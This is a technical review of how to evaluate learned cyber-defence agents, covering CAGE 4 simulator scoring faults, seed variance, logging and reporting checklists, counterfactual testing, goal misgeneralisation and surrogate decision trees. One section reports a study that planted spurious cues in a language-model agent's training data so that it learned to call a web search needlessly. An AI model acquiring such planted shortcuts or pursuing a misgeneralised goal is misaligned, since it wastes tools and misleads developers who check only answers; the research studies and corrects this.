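CAGE 4 has a different kind of fault, in how its simulator handles orders. Rice and colleagues studied KEEP and H-MARL Expert, the two CAGE 4 defenders whose code and trained models are public. KEEP represents the network as a graph, and H-MARL Expert splits its decisions between a higher and a lower level. Other researchers use both as standard baselines.

Actions in CAGE 4 take time, and a Restore takes five steps. Suppose a blue agent orders a Restore of host A at step 10, which will finish at step 14. At step 11 it sees signs of a break-in on host B and orders a Restore there as well. The simulator then does the following:

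1. It checks whether the agent already has an action in progress. Because it does, the simulator discards the new order without queuing it or returning an error.
2. It records the agent's action for step 11 as Sleep, which means doing nothing.
3. It charges the team one point for the discarded Restore, because it calculates the charge from the orders it receives and not from the actions it runs.

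If the agent repeats the order at steps 12, 13 and 14, the team loses three more points. Rice and colleagues confirmed this by sending four Restores to an agent that was already running one. Each one lowered the score by a point, and none changed what the agent did.

The simulator's maintainers say the discarding is intentional, and the documentation tells agents to wait until an action is complete. But it does not explain what happens to an agent that fails to wait, and its reward tables omit the penalty for Restores. The standard observation also leaves out the flag that marks an agent as busy, so an agent that relies on that observation has to track its own action times.

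KEEP and H-MARL avoid the problem because their own code reads the busy flag. To measure the check's effect, Rice and colleagues switched it off in the trained H-MARL defender and reran the same 100 episodes. The defender sent an average of 145.98 Restores per episode to busy agents, and its mean return fell from −136.43 to −282.41, a loss of exactly 145.98 points. The simulator carried out the same actions at every step of every episode in both runs, so the network went through the same events despite the lower score.

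KEEP lost 99.58 points in the same test. Its episodes changed because skipping the check alters the random numbers the policy draws, but the penalty for extra Restores accounts for the whole loss.

Discarded orders can also make an agent seem to have a fault it does not have. Rice and colleagues added a scripted supervisor that knew which hosts were compromised and overrode the defenders' choices by ordering Restores, then tested it against a more aggressive attacker they had designed. The supervisor recovered 48.7% of the extra damage this attacker did to KEEP, but only 14.0% for H-MARL. They first concluded that H-MARL's design was harder to direct, but its agents were busy more of the time, so the simulator carried out only 35.8% of the supervisor's orders, compared with 60.5% for KEEP. When the supervisor waited for agents to be idle, the shares recovered were 58.7% and 67.3%. The remaining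 difference may be due to chance.

### How much of the score is the charge

In the matched test runs, KEEP scored −187.32 and H-MARL −136.43, a gap of 50.89 points. KEEP ordered 77.46 Restores per episode and H-MARL 37.20. Each Restore carries a one-point penalty, so KEEP's extra Restores account for 40.3 points of the gap. Without the penalty, KEEP would have scored about −109.9 and H-MARL about −99.2.

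It is reasonable to penalise a defender that rebuilds twice as many machines, so H-MARL's lead is not necessarily an error. Both defenders wait for their agents, so nearly all of these Restores ran, and the simulator's code describes the deduction as a penalty for the host's downtime. But the size of the gap depends on the penalty someone chose for each Restore, which the reward tables do not mention. If that penalty were half a point, the same behaviour would give a gap of about 31 points. A researcher who sees only the two totals might conclude that H-MARL is much better at stopping attacks, when most of its measured advantage comes from restoring less often.

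### How much of the score is chance

KEEP chooses its actions partly at random, as many trained policies do. The official evaluation script fixes the random seed, the number that determines a sequence of random draws, for the simulated network but not for the policy. When Rice and colleagues ran the same two-episode command twice, they got scores of −196.5 and −181.

To find out how much this matters, they ran KEEP on the same 100 episodes with four different policy seeds. For a given episode, the return varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 59.39 points. The differences between the episodes themselves had a standard deviation of only 21.03. The share of the variance due to the policy's own random choices is therefore

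$$\frac{59.39^2}{59.39^2 + 21.03^2} \approx 0.89$$

The 95% interval for this share is wide, from 72% to nearly 100%, because a few extreme episodes have a large influence. The same figures give the standard error of a mean over 100 episodes:

$$\sqrt{\frac{59.39^2 + 21.03^2}{100}} \approx 6.3$$

A published score is therefore one draw from a range of possible scores. The first two entries on the CAGE 4 leaderboard are 4.65 points apart. If their scores vary as much as KEEP's, the standard error of the difference is about 8.9 points, so their order could easily be chance. The 50.89-point gap between KEEP and H-MARL is far too large to be chance. But two runs of the same KEEP policy differed by as much as 14.9 points, so the 10.6 points that remain between the defenders after subtracting the charge may mean very little.

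Fixing the policy seed would let other people reproduce a score, but that score would still be only one sample. To estimate the typical score, a tester has to run the agent with several seeds and report the spread.

Training adds more variation. Rice and colleagues repaired faults in the seeding of KEEP's training code, then retrained it from three seeds. The agents averaged −317, −219 and −190. The released model scores about −191, so its score is attainable, but a single training run could produce a much weaker defender. The repairs were needed partly because the released code starts every training episode from the same network layout, which does not reward an agent for learning rules that work on other layouts. In the one run where Rice and colleagues kept the single layout, the agent finished 70 points below its counterpart, although it had been ahead at all four earlier checkpoints they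 compared.

### What an evaluation record must hold

The CAGE 4 evaluation script saves the observations, the executed actions and the total return of each episode. These are not enough to discover any of the faults above. The following steps from an invented log, based on the earlier case of hosts A and B, show what else a developer needs.

| Step | Action ordered | Action executed | Restore charge | Other reward | Hosts the attacker holds |
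|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Restore A | Restore A begins | −1 | 0 | A |
| 11 | Restore B | Restore A continues | −1 | 0 | A, B |
| 12 | Restore B | Restore A continues | −1 | −2 | A, B |
| 15 | Restore B | Restore B begins | −1 | −2 | B |

CAGE 4's own record would list the agent's action at steps 11 and 12 as Sleep. A developer would probably conclude that the agent had missed the break-in on host B and might retrain it to recognise the signs sooner. The column of orders shows that the agent responded immediately but its order never ran, so the developer should fix the timing instead.

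Recording only the orders would mislead in the opposite direction. One of the scripted supervisors that Rice and colleagues tested ordered 402 Restores per episode, but only about 74 ran, so counting orders would make it look more than five times as active as it was. The record therefore needs to include both the action ordered and the action executed.

The check also needs the reward split into its components. That supervisor scored 333 points worse than KEEP alone. When it held its orders back until agents were idle, exactly the same actions ran and it scored within 6 points of KEEP. Penalties for discarded Restores accounted for the difference, which is very hard to see unless they are listed separately from the total. CybORG has a function meant to break the reward down, but it fails with an error in CAGE 4.

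A developer can use the true state to judge whether an action was correct, provided the log shows when that state was recorded. Rice and colleagues at first mistakenly compared each of KEEP's Restores with the state of the host after the Restore had finished. By then a successful Restore had removed the intruder, so it looked unnecessary. Fewer than one in a hundred Restores seemed correct, but 45.6% were correct when compared with the state one step earlier. The ground-truth score of Bates and colleagues also needs the number of compromised hosts partway through the step. A log that saves the state before the step, after each agent's move and at the end would be enough both to judge actions and to compute this score.

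Finally, the record needs the random seeds for the network, the policy's choices and the training run. These let a developer replay an episode exactly, change one thing and see the effect, as Rice and colleagues did when they switched off H-MARL's check.

CAGE 4 already saves the agent's observations, and they should be kept. The true state shows whether a Restore was necessary, but evaluators need the observations to tell whether the agent could have known that.

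### What to publish with a score

Few readers will work through such a log, so Rice and colleagues propose a checklist of five things to report with every published score.

- **Artifact.** The exact trained model and code version, and whether the model is the released one or a retrained copy.
- **Sampling and spread.** The seeds, the number of episodes, what any "±" figure measures, and whether the policy samples its actions or always takes the most probable one. KEEP scores −187 when it samples and −552 when it does not.
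- **Criterion and scenario.** What the score measures, by what rule and on which network. If it is a share of correct actions, the authors should say what counts as correct. KEEP's Restores are 45.6% correct when judged by the true state, but 71.6% when judged by whether the agent's observations had flagged the host.
- **Adversary.** Which attacker the defender faced. Against the more aggressive attacker, H-MARL's score falls from −136 to −843.
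- **Counting.** Whether action counts refer to orders or to executed actions, how many Restores the defender ordered and how many ran, and whether the simulator charged for all of them.

They checked five published comparisons of CAGE 4 defenders or attackers against the first four items, and none met all four. Action counts can also reveal inconsistencies. One of the five papers reports a score of −146.2 for a defender called HC-MARL and, in a separate set of trials, about 232 Restores per episode. The standard penalty for that many Restores would exceed the entire reported loss. Either the score leaves out the penalty or the defender restored far less often in the scored runs, but the paper does not give enough information to tell which.

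The checklist makes scores comparable, but it does not ensure that the reward measures the right thing. Authors could report all five items for a defender that lets attackers in on every step and removes them before they are counted. The evidence for the checklist also comes from only one simulator and two learned defenders. The discarded orders cannot occur in the second CAGE challenge, where every action finishes in a single step.

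### Preventing the faults when building an environment

*Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026) gives more general advice. It draws on a November 2025 workshop where 25 specialists from universities, companies and government discussed how to build training environments for network defenders. The paper divides the gap between a simulator and a real network into two parts. The virtualisation gap is the difference between the simulated machines, users and attackers and real ones. The modelling gap comes from turning the defence of the network into observations, actions, time steps and a reward. Every fault described above belongs to the modelling gap, so a developer can run real software on virtual machines and still have all of them.

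They also warn against "magic" observations, which contain facts that no monitoring tool could supply, such as a bit indicating whether a host is compromised. An agent that learns to rely on such a bit will not have it in a real network. Cyberwheel, another simulator, avoids this by building its observations from existing detection tools.

Hicks and colleagues also advise designers to give actions realistic durations and to test how far a policy depends on the turn order. CAGE 4 follows the first recommendation, and its discarded orders are a side effect. Once an action can last several steps, the designer has to decide what happens to an order that arrives in the meantime. Two other recommendations from the same paper would have dealt with this, which are to prevent the agent from choosing actions that are currently impossible and to make sure that an action's effects appear in later observations.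 For CAGE 4, Rice and colleagues suggest rejecting orders that arrive mid-action with an error, adding the busy flag to the standard observation, and penalizing only Restores that the simulator accepts.

How a developer blocks impossible actions can affect what the agent learns. KEEP's training code skips busy agents and adds any reward from those steps to the agent's next decision. If a Restore prevents damage while it is running, the credit goes to whatever the agent does next. Rice and colleagues trained four pairs of agents, with this check on for one agent in each pair and off for the other. After 100 rounds, the agents trained without the check performed better in all four pairs. From 200 to 400 rounds, they performed worse in all four, even when the check was on during testing. Four pairs is a small sample, and the experiment does not separate the effect of misplaced credit from the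 check's other effects. It does show that this check, which most developers inherit without noticing, can change which of two agents looks better.

For evaluation, Hicks and colleagues recommend several independent training runs and direct measures of what happens on the network, such as how often the attacker reaches hosts, which hosts it reaches and where the defender acts most. They want designers to justify the reward by the purpose of the defence, and to keep it sparse where possible. The advice on sparse rewards should not count as independent support for the findings of Bates and colleagues, because it cites their work and the two papers share two authors. In general, the guidance is considered expert opinion, and Hicks and colleagues did not test whether environments built this way produce better defenders.

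Fixing a simulator that is already widely used means that new scores are no longer comparable with old ones. When a user reported a related inconsistency in CAGE 4's penalties in 2024, the maintainers replied that they would probably leave the code alone for this reason and update the documentation. A developer who fixes a private copy can still allow comparison by testing each agent on both versions and publishing both scores.

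## Testing an agent by changing one thing at a time

A complete log shows what a defender did and what state the network was in, but not which part of an observation led to an action. To find that out, a tester changes the suspected part, leaves everything else alone and checks whether the behaviour changes.

Suppose a blue agent seems to restore servers because of an alert on one office machine, the one from which the scripted attacker always starts. The test has four steps:

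1. Name the suspected shortcut precisely enough to switch it on and off. Here it is the alert on that machine.
2. Build counterfactual pairs, for example by taking 200 recorded observations that contain the alert and making a copy of each without it.
3. Run the policy on both versions with the same random seeds.
4. Average the differences and calculate an interval.

Say the agent chooses Restore in 106 of the observations with the alert and in 80 of the copies without it. In *b* = 30 pairs it restores only when the alert is present, and in *c* = 4 pairs only when it is absent. With *n* = 200 pairs, the estimated effect and its standard error are

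$$\hat{\Delta} = \frac{b-c}{n} = 0.13, \qquad \mathrm{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}} \approx 0.028$$

The alert therefore raises the Restore rate by 13 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 8 to 18. Comparing 200 observations with 200 unrelated ones would have made the interval almost twice as wide, because the two sets would also differ in everything else that affects a Restore.

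### Keeping the changed input possible

A neural network outputs an action for any string of 52 bits, including strings that no computer network could generate. In the second CAGE challenge, each host has four bits, and firewalls force the attacker to go through the office and enterprise machines to reach the operational server, as Bates and colleagues describe. The simulator therefore cannot produce an observation in which the operational server is compromised at the first step. The agent was not trained on such inputs, so a strange response to one is not evidence of how it would behave on a real network.

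Flow records have the same problem. If a tester doubles a flow's duration but leaves the amount of data and the data rate unchanged, the three numbers are inconsistent. The two observations being compared should differ in one cause and everything that follows from it. The safest way is usually to change the cause in the simulator, for instance by starting the attack from another machine, and let the simulator produce the new observation.

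Even then, a second thing can change unintentionally. Rice and colleagues compared two hand-written CAGE 4 defenders that were meant to differ only in whether they deployed decoys. Each had a scripted supervisor that ordered Restores. The defender with decoys scored 243.6 points worse, which suggested that decoys did harm. But deploying decoys kept its agents busier, so the simulator discarded more of the supervisor's Restores and ran only 26.4 per episode, compared with 39.3 for the other defender. When all orders were held until agents were idle, the gap shrank to 40.7 points.

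### Changes that spread through an episode

The pairs above test single decisions. Measuring a shortcut's effect on a whole episode is harder, because a defender's actions affect what it observes next. If the alert makes the agent restore a server at step 3 instead of inspecting another host, the attacker faces a different network at step 4, and by step 20 the two episodes may have little in common. The difference in return fairly measures the total effect, but it does not show that the agent used the alert at any later step. To test later steps, the tester needs single-decision pairs built from observations late in the episode.

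Matched seeds help only until the agent's behaviour changes. In most of the CAGE 4 comparisons, the two runs of an episode share their random draws up to the first changed action and then diverge. When Rice and colleagues compared runs of KEEP that differed only in the policy seed, the difference in return per episode had a standard deviation of 62 to 101 points. With 100 episodes, a 95% interval therefore extends 12 to 20 points on either side of the estimate. A margin of 10 points would require roughly 150 to 390 episodes.

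Counting wins instead of averaging returns can also mislead. In the most lopsided of these comparisons, one run of KEEP beat another run of the same policy in 66 of 100 episodes, which would be significant under a standard sign test. Comparing runs of the unchanged agent first is therefore worthwhile, because it shows how large a difference chance produces.

### A planted shortcut in a language-model agent

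Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, ran this kind of test on a language-model agent in which they had planted a shortcut. The agent answers questions and can call two tools, a web search and a Python interpreter. Its training set contained 500 factual questions, for which searching helps, and 500 mathematics problems, for which Python helps. In each experiment they added one cue to every factual question and none to the mathematics problems. The cue was either a label imitating an entry in a web index, the tag "REFERENCE", or an instruction to put the final answer between answer tags. None of these affects whether a question needs a search.

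The agent received a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, so an unnecessary search did not lower its reward as long as the answer was still correct.

Yang and colleagues then took mathematics problems that were not in the training set and gave the agent each one with and without the cue. These problems belong to a group that never appeared in training, so an average error rate on data like the training set could not have revealed a fault there. Their measure is the change in the tool-call rate:

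$$\Delta\mathrm{Tool} = \hat{\pi}(T_s \mid x_c, a) - \hat{\pi}(T_s \mid x_c)$$

Here $x_c$ is the question, $a$ is the cue, $T_s$ is the suspect tool and $\hat{\pi}$ is the observed rate at which the agent calls that tool. A positive difference counts as a shortcut only if the tool gives no advantage on the task. The training problems come from DeepMath, and GSM8K is a separate set of school-level word problems.

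| Cue planted in training | Test problems | Search rate with cue | Search rate without | Accuracy with cue | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web-index label | GSM8K | 40.1% | 0.9% | 83.0% | 84.4% |
| Web-index label | DeepMath | 22.6% | 2.7% | 53.4% | 54.0% |
| "REFERENCE" tag | GSM8K | 21.3% | 1.2% | 86.4% | 89.2% |
| "REFERENCE" tag | DeepMath | 9.5% | 1.8% | 56.4% | 57.8% |
| Answer-tag instruction | GSM8K | 9.5% | 0.0% | 81.6% | 93.4% |
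| Answer-tag instruction | DeepMath | 23.4% | 1.7% | 48.8% | 57.4% |

In the first row, the label raised the search rate by 39.2 percentage points and lowered accuracy by 1.4. All the published accuracies are multiples of 0.2%, so each test probably had 500 problems. With that many, a 1.4-point difference could easily be chance. A developer who checked only the answers would probably have noticed nothing, although the agent was searching the web on about two in five word problems.

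The label might have prompted searches even without this training. To check, Yang and colleagues trained another agent on the same questions with no cue. The label raised that agent's search rate by only 1.4 points, so almost all of the effect came from the planted correlation.

The answer-tag instruction, by contrast, lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 11.8 points, which a test of answers would have caught. Searching can't explain the whole drop, because the agent searched on at most 9.5% of the problems. Even if every search had turned a correct answer into a wrong one, more than two points would remain unexplained.

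### When the shortcut formed

Yang and colleagues also tried the reverse. They planted programming cues, such as the header of a Python notebook cell, in the mathematics problems and looked for unnecessary Python calls on factual questions. The cues had little or no more effect than they had on an agent trained without them.

Yang and colleagues suggest that an agent starts using a cue as a shortcut to a tool only once it has learned to use that tool well. Over the 30 training steps, accuracy on held-out factual questions rose from about 45% to 75%, while accuracy on mathematics stayed between 45% and 50%. But the programming cues might have been weaker than the search cues, so they swapped the two. Search cues planted in the mathematics problems still produced no shortcut to Python. Programming cues planted in the factual questions raised the search rate by at most 3.5 points, even though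 the agent had learned to search. They conclude that competence with a tool makes the shortcut possible and that a cue whose meaning fits the tool makes the shortcut stronger.

The swap supports the claim about meaning better than the one about competence. The agent learned one task and failed to improve on the other, but the tasks also used different tools, so another difference between searching and running Python could have produced the same pattern. A clearer test would train the agent until it also improved at mathematics, then check whether the missing shortcut appeared. If competence matters, developers should repeat their shortcut tests as an agent improves, because an agent that passes early in training may fail later.

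The effect also depended on the strength of the correlation. Yang and colleagues used the answer-tag instruction as the cue and varied the share of cue-bearing training questions that were factual. On DeepMath, the instruction raised the search rate by 21.7 points when the share was 100% and by about 12 points at 90% and 80%, but did not raise it at 70%. This looks like a threshold, although the rate rose by 2.1 points at 50%, where the cue carried no information, so small differences in this series mean little.

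### Rewarding only necessary tool calls

The repair adds a penalty for each unnecessary call. A second language model, GPT-5 Nano, reads the question and the call and judges whether a competent model could have answered correctly without the tool. The total reward is

$$r = r^{\text{task}} - 0.5\,u$$

where $r^{\text{task}}$ is 1 for a correct answer and $u$ is the number of calls judged unnecessary. A correct answer with two such calls earns nothing, the same as a wrong answer with none. After training with this reward, the search rate on mathematics was at most 0.3% in every condition, with or without the cue. GSM8K accuracy was between 88.8% and 92.8%, about the same as for the agents trained without a cue, or better.

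These results cover only mathematics problems, where the right number of searches is close to zero. An agent that had stopped searching entirely would pass the same test. To rule this out, a developer would have to check that the repaired agent still searches on factual questions and answers them as well as before. The repair also depends on the judge. If the judge were wrong about what is necessary, the agent would learn the same error.

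Yang and colleagues used a model with 7 billion parameters, which is small and now dated, and trained it once per condition. The effect appeared for all three cues on both sets of problems, so its existence doesn't depend on a single run, though its measured size might. They also planted perfect correlations in a small synthetic dataset, and correlations in real training data would rarely be perfect. None of the tasks involved security. An agent that investigates alerts could plausibly acquire a similar habit if, for example, every training case that needed a malware scan came from the same alert feed, but this experiment doesn't measure how often that happens.

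### Changing the environment to separate two goals

To detect goal misgeneralisation, a tester has to build an environment in which the intended goal and the learned one require different actions, because there is often no single input to switch off.

In the standard example, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco Di Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022), the researchers trained an agent on CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs past obstacles to collect a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they then put the coin in random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. They counted these cases separately from those where the agent died or got stuck, because an agent can be said to pursue the wrong goal only if it has kept its skills.

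An agent running to the right will sometimes hit the coin by accident, so the test needs a baseline. In a follow-up, *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023), a trained agent collected a randomly placed coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for the baseline agent. The small advantage could come from avoiding hazards better rather than from seeking the coin, and the trained agent ran straight past coins.

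*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a separate paper that replicated the experiment, found that varying the coins' positions within the last fifth of each training level was enough for the agent to collect them wherever they appeared in testing.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reports that agents trained on randomly varied grid worlds could still learn the wrong goal, which suggests that variety alone is not a reliable fix. Ordinary training maximises the average return. If the intended and wrong goals conflict in only one level in a thousand, an agent that fails every such level loses at most 0.1% of its possible return. The alternative is to train for the lowest worst-case regret, where regret is the gap between the agent's return in an environment and the best return possible there, so that a failure counts in full however rare the level is. Current methods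 for doing this were more robust than ordinary training, but they did not always find the policy with the lowest worst-case regret.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that learn one goal after another. They trained 108 agents in mazes, first to reach an object of one colour and shape and then, for 96 of them, a different object. Each agent then faced 276 pairs of objects, 100 times each, and they recorded which object it reached first. To check whether the choices were consistent, they gave every object a score $s$ and modelled the probability of choosing A over B as

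$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

Scores fitted to three quarters of the object pairs predicted which object the agents chose more often in 89.7% of the remaining pairs, so the agents had fairly stable preferences even among objects they had never seen together. Shape influenced their choices more than colour. After the second stage of training, the agents still favoured features of the first goal, even when the new goal did not include them. If the two goals shared a feature, the agents valued it more and largely failed to learn the second goal's new feature.

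If these results carried over to a network defender, retraining it on a new objective might leave the old one partly in place. A tester would then need to know the earlier stages of training to decide which goals to separate. Results from toy mazes can't establish that defenders behave this way, but the test would be easy to adapt. The tester would attack the old target and the new one at the same time and count how often the agent protects each one first.

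### Making the task easier

If a changed environment is harder than the original, a lower score might only mean that the agent lacks the skill. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) avoided this ambiguity in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* by simplifying classic Atari games, for example by stopping the traffic in a game about crossing a road.

One of their examples is Pong, a table tennis game against a computer opponent. The opponent's paddle follows the ball, so the paddle's height is a good guide to the ball's. Earlier work had found that agents rely on this, and that their scores fall when the opponent is hidden. Blüml and colleagues built a version in which the opponent stays still while the ball travels towards the agent. Importance maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that influence a decision, would not have revealed the shortcut.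 They mark the ball and both paddles, which one would also expect for an agent that tracks the ball properly.

About 130 people played 15 of the games and one modified version of each. They did better on 13 of the modified versions, slightly worse on one and clearly worse on another, a maze game with a new layout. The learned agents mostly did much worse on the modified versions. Even IMPALA, which handled the changes best among the agents that learn directly from the screen image, lost more than half its score on 10 of the 15.

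Blüml and colleagues take these drops in score as proof that the agents rely on shortcuts. This is convincing for Pong, where the change removes a cue that people already suspected, but less so for the other games, because a network that has seen only moving traffic might fail on any unfamiliar picture, whatever rule it follows. Changes of colour did not affect agents that receive a list of objects instead of an image, but most changes to the gameplay still lowered their scores. Failure on an easier task therefore rules out lack of skill as the explanation but does not identify the cue. The agents in the study are also small networks trained on one game each, so the title claims far more than the experiment can support.

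### Changed networks and attackers

In *Beyond CAGE*, Wolk, Applebaum and colleagues (2022) ran a similar test on their entries to the second CAGE challenge. These defenders are old, but the test is still a useful model. It uses three modified networks. Scenario 3 swaps the identities and operating systems of four office machines and changes the order in which the attacker discovers hosts. Scenario 4 swaps two enterprise servers in the same way but leaves the attack route unchanged. Scenario 5 keeps all the machines and gives the attacker extra routes from the office machines to the enterprise servers.

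Each score below is the sum of the mean returns against B-line and Meander for three episode lengths. Multi-Ensemble, which came second in the contest, takes a vote among 37 models. Transfer Learning is a single model trained on a sequence of settings, and Tuned PPO is a single model trained against both attackers. HPPO has one policy to choose the action and another to choose the host.

| Defender | Original network | Scenario 3 | Scenario 4 | Scenario 5 |
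|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Ensemble | −57.1 | −140.9 | −172.3 | −71.2 |
| Transfer Learning | −69.9 | −131.9 | −132.4 | −87.6 |
| Tuned PPO | −73.4 | −95.2 | −165.6 | −74.3 |
| HPPO | −120.2 | −176.9 | −255.6 | −117.4 |

(The published total for Multi-Ensemble in Scenario 3 is −166.2, but its six parts add up to −140.9. The printed figure matches the total of another defender, so it is probably a copying error.)

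Exchanging two servers tripled the best defender's losses. Each bit of the observation refers to one host, so the agents had learned facts about individual machines, including which decoys work on which operating system. After the exchange, those decoys no longer suited the machines. The score of a simple rule that only restores hosts changed by no more than a few percent, so the new networks were not much harder in themselves. Losses were much smaller in Scenario 5, which Wolk and colleagues consider the most realistic of the three because a company usually knows what its machines are but not every route between them.

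They also changed the attacker. Meander never attacks a host that it has already successfully exploited, even if the defender has since removed the attacker from it. Their variant, RandomMeander, may attack any host it knows about, including those it already holds, so it wastes many turns. Against RandomMeander, the scores of HPPO and of a defender that does nothing improved, the latter from −972 to −794, but Multi-Ensemble's score fell from −19.5 to −26.8 and Tuned PPO's from −22.8 to −37.5.

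Wolk and colleagues describe RandomMeander as less efficient than Meander but harder for learned agents to defend against. The do-nothing defender is a poor test of that difficulty because it never clears a host, so the attacker never has a reason to return. The restore-only rule does clear hosts, and it also scored slightly better against RandomMeander than against Meander. The learned agents probably did worse because they had learned from training against Meander that a cleaned host stays clean, which is true of that script but of few real intruders.

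More recent tests also find that defenders are sensitive to the attacker. *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) trained defenders that represent the network as a graph, with either B-line or Meander picked at random as the attacker in each episode. Against unfamiliar attackers, these defenders performed about as well as HPPO, so the graph brought no clear gain there. *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks* (2025) addresses changes in topology. It proposes additions meant to let existing agents defend CAGE 4 networks of different shapes and sizes without retraining.

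Rice and colleagues went further in separating their changes. Their aggressive CAGE 4 attacker spends more of its actions than the standard one on gaining control and causing damage, and it prefers to return to hosts that it already controls. Changing only the choice of actions lowered KEEP's score from −187 to −317. Adding the preference for controlled hosts in stages lowered it to −325, −539, −773, −928 and finally −1,116. Most of the fall therefore appeared only with the second change, but that change might have a smaller effect without the first, and this series did not include it alone. The aggressive attacker is also more destructive, so the fall does not show how much of KEEP's policy was specific to the attacker it trained against. A defender trained against the aggressive attacker would be a fairer comparison.

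### Perturbing the actions

All the tests so far require a suspected cause of the agent's behavior. In *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Kekić, Schneider and colleagues (2025) ask the more open question of why a policy succeeds in some episodes and fails in others. They add a small random shift to every action of a trained agent and record what happens. Because the shifts are random, the researchers can separate the effects of an action from whatever led the agent to choose it.

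From many such episodes they learn a causal model with only two variables:

$$Z = \tau(\text{states}, \text{actions}), \qquad Y = \alpha Z + \text{noise}$$

*Y* is the return, and *Z* is a single number that the function $\tau$ calculates from the whole episode. Another function, $\omega$, converts the random shifts into a change in *Z*. Training adjusts both functions until the small model responds to the shifts in nearly the same way as the full system. Kekić and colleagues keep $\tau$ readable by making it a sum of separate contributions, one from each variable at each time step. A developer can then plot which values at which time steps go with a high or low return.

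They tested the method on a simulated motor that has to swing a pendulum upright. One policy received more reward when the pendulum swung clockwise, although the task is symmetrical. For another policy, the method indicated that more torque in one direction near the end would help. Recordings confirmed that this policy often let the pendulum tip over and then swung it through a full turn to recover. In simulated table tennis, the method showed that a robot arm lost points when it swung too early and that it had trouble with balls that bounced close to the net.

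Kekić and colleagues also prove that if a perfect match between the two models exists, it is unique apart from scale and offset. The proof assumes, among other things, that the noise in each variable is additive. In real tasks the models match only approximately, so the guarantee does not strictly apply.

The method would need changes before it could explain a network defender. Restore is a discrete action, so it can't be shifted by a small amount as torque can. Kekić and colleagues suggest perturbing the numbers a policy uses to calculate its action probabilities, but they did not test this in their experiments. The method also adds up separate contributions, so it can't represent a cause that depends on a combination, such as a Restore that helps only if the neighbouring host is clean. Finally, the result explains what the return depends on, which may differ from what the policy responds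 to. A developer who learned that early Restores raise the return would still need counterfactual pairs to find out what triggers them.

### Shortcuts that nobody has named

Yang and colleagues knew which cue to test because they had planted it, and the modified version of Pong followed from an earlier discovery. A developer who doesn't know which feature to suspect can try features one by one, or search automatically for the smallest change that alters a decision. In the second CAGE challenge, flipping each bit of one observation takes 52 tests. Flipping every pair of bits takes 1,326 and every group of three takes 22,100, and many of the resulting inputs would be impossible. A negative result rules out dependence only on the features that the tester changed, and only in the situations tested.

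Random perturbations don't require a guess, but they reveal only patterns in recorded variables and in situations the simulator produces. Meander's rule against returning to a cleaned host is not among the 52 bits and is the same in every episode. A tester could flip bits indefinitely without finding that a defender depends on the rule, and would have no reason to change it without first reading the attacker's code.

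## Turning a learned model into a readable decision tree

A developer who doesn't suspect a particular feature can try to read the model's whole decision rule. Nobody can read a large neural network directly, so the developer reads a surrogate model, usually a decision tree, which reaches a decision through a series of yes-or-no questions about the input. The questions near the top affect the most cases, so an odd one there, such as a question about a port number, gives the developer something specific to test.

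The method needs no access to the model's internals. The developer runs the model on many inputs, records its decisions, and fits a tree to those decisions instead of the true labels. A good surrogate tree therefore misclassifies the same flows as the model.

### How Trustee builds its tree

Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022), in *AI/ML for Network Security*, presented Trustee, a tool for models that analyse network traffic. With the settings they suggest as a starting point, it works as follows:

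1. Run the model on the whole dataset and replace the true labels with its decisions.
2. Draw a random 30% of the data, set part of it aside, and fit a tree to the rest.
3. Find the cases in the part set aside where the tree and the model disagree. Add them to the dataset again with the model's decisions, so that later trees are more likely to see them.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are 50 trees, and keep the one with the highest fidelity.
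5. Prune that tree to the ten branches that cover the most cases. (A branch is one path from the top question to a decision.)
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until there are ten pruned trees, and return the one that agrees most, on average, with the other nine.

For a classifier, Trustee measures fidelity by the F1 score, treating the model's decisions as correct. Suppose the model flags 100 of 1,000 flows and the tree flags 95, of which 90 are the same flows. The tree's F1 is then 0.92. The two agree on 98.5% of all flows, but mostly because both pass over the harmless ones. For a model that outputs a number, such as an anomaly score, Trustee uses R-squared:

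$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

Here $y_i$ is the model's output for case *i*, $\hat{y}_i$ is the tree's, and $\bar{y}$ is the average of the model's outputs. A tree that matches the model exactly scores 1, one that always outputs $\bar{y}$ scores 0, and one that does worse than that scores below 0.

Pruning is necessary because an unpruned tree can have thousands of nodes (questions and final decisions). Jacobs and colleagues argue that the small branches mostly reflect quirks of the training data. That may often be true, but a rare attack can also occupy a single small branch, which pruning by the number of cases would delete.

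Step 6 guards against an unlucky random sample by choosing the most typical of the ten trees. In 50 runs without this step, most of the trees agreed closely, but a few matched the others on only about 80% of decisions. The most typical tree could still misrepresent the model, because all ten trees learned from the same data.

Trustee also produces a trust report, which shows the pruned tree with the number of cases on each branch, what happens when the developer removes the top features and retrains the model, and how the values of each important feature are distributed. If accuracy hardly falls after a removal, other features probably carry the same information. Someone who knows the protocols still has to judge whether a question in the tree makes sense. The netUnicorn paper later used Trustee between rounds of data collection.

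### What the trees exposed in four published models

Jacobs and colleagues could examine only models with public code and data, and they do not claim that these models are representative. All of the models are now several years old.

| Model and dataset | Original result | Fidelity | What the tree asked about | Result of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, ISCX VPN-nonVPN | Precision and recall of at least 99.9% | 1.00 | Three header bytes | F1 unchanged at 0.955 with those bytes altered, 0.398 with the first 128 altered |
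| Random forest, CIC-IDS-2017 | F1 of 1.00 on Heartbleed | 0.99 | Largest packet from the server | F1 of 0 on 1,000 new Heartbleed attacks |
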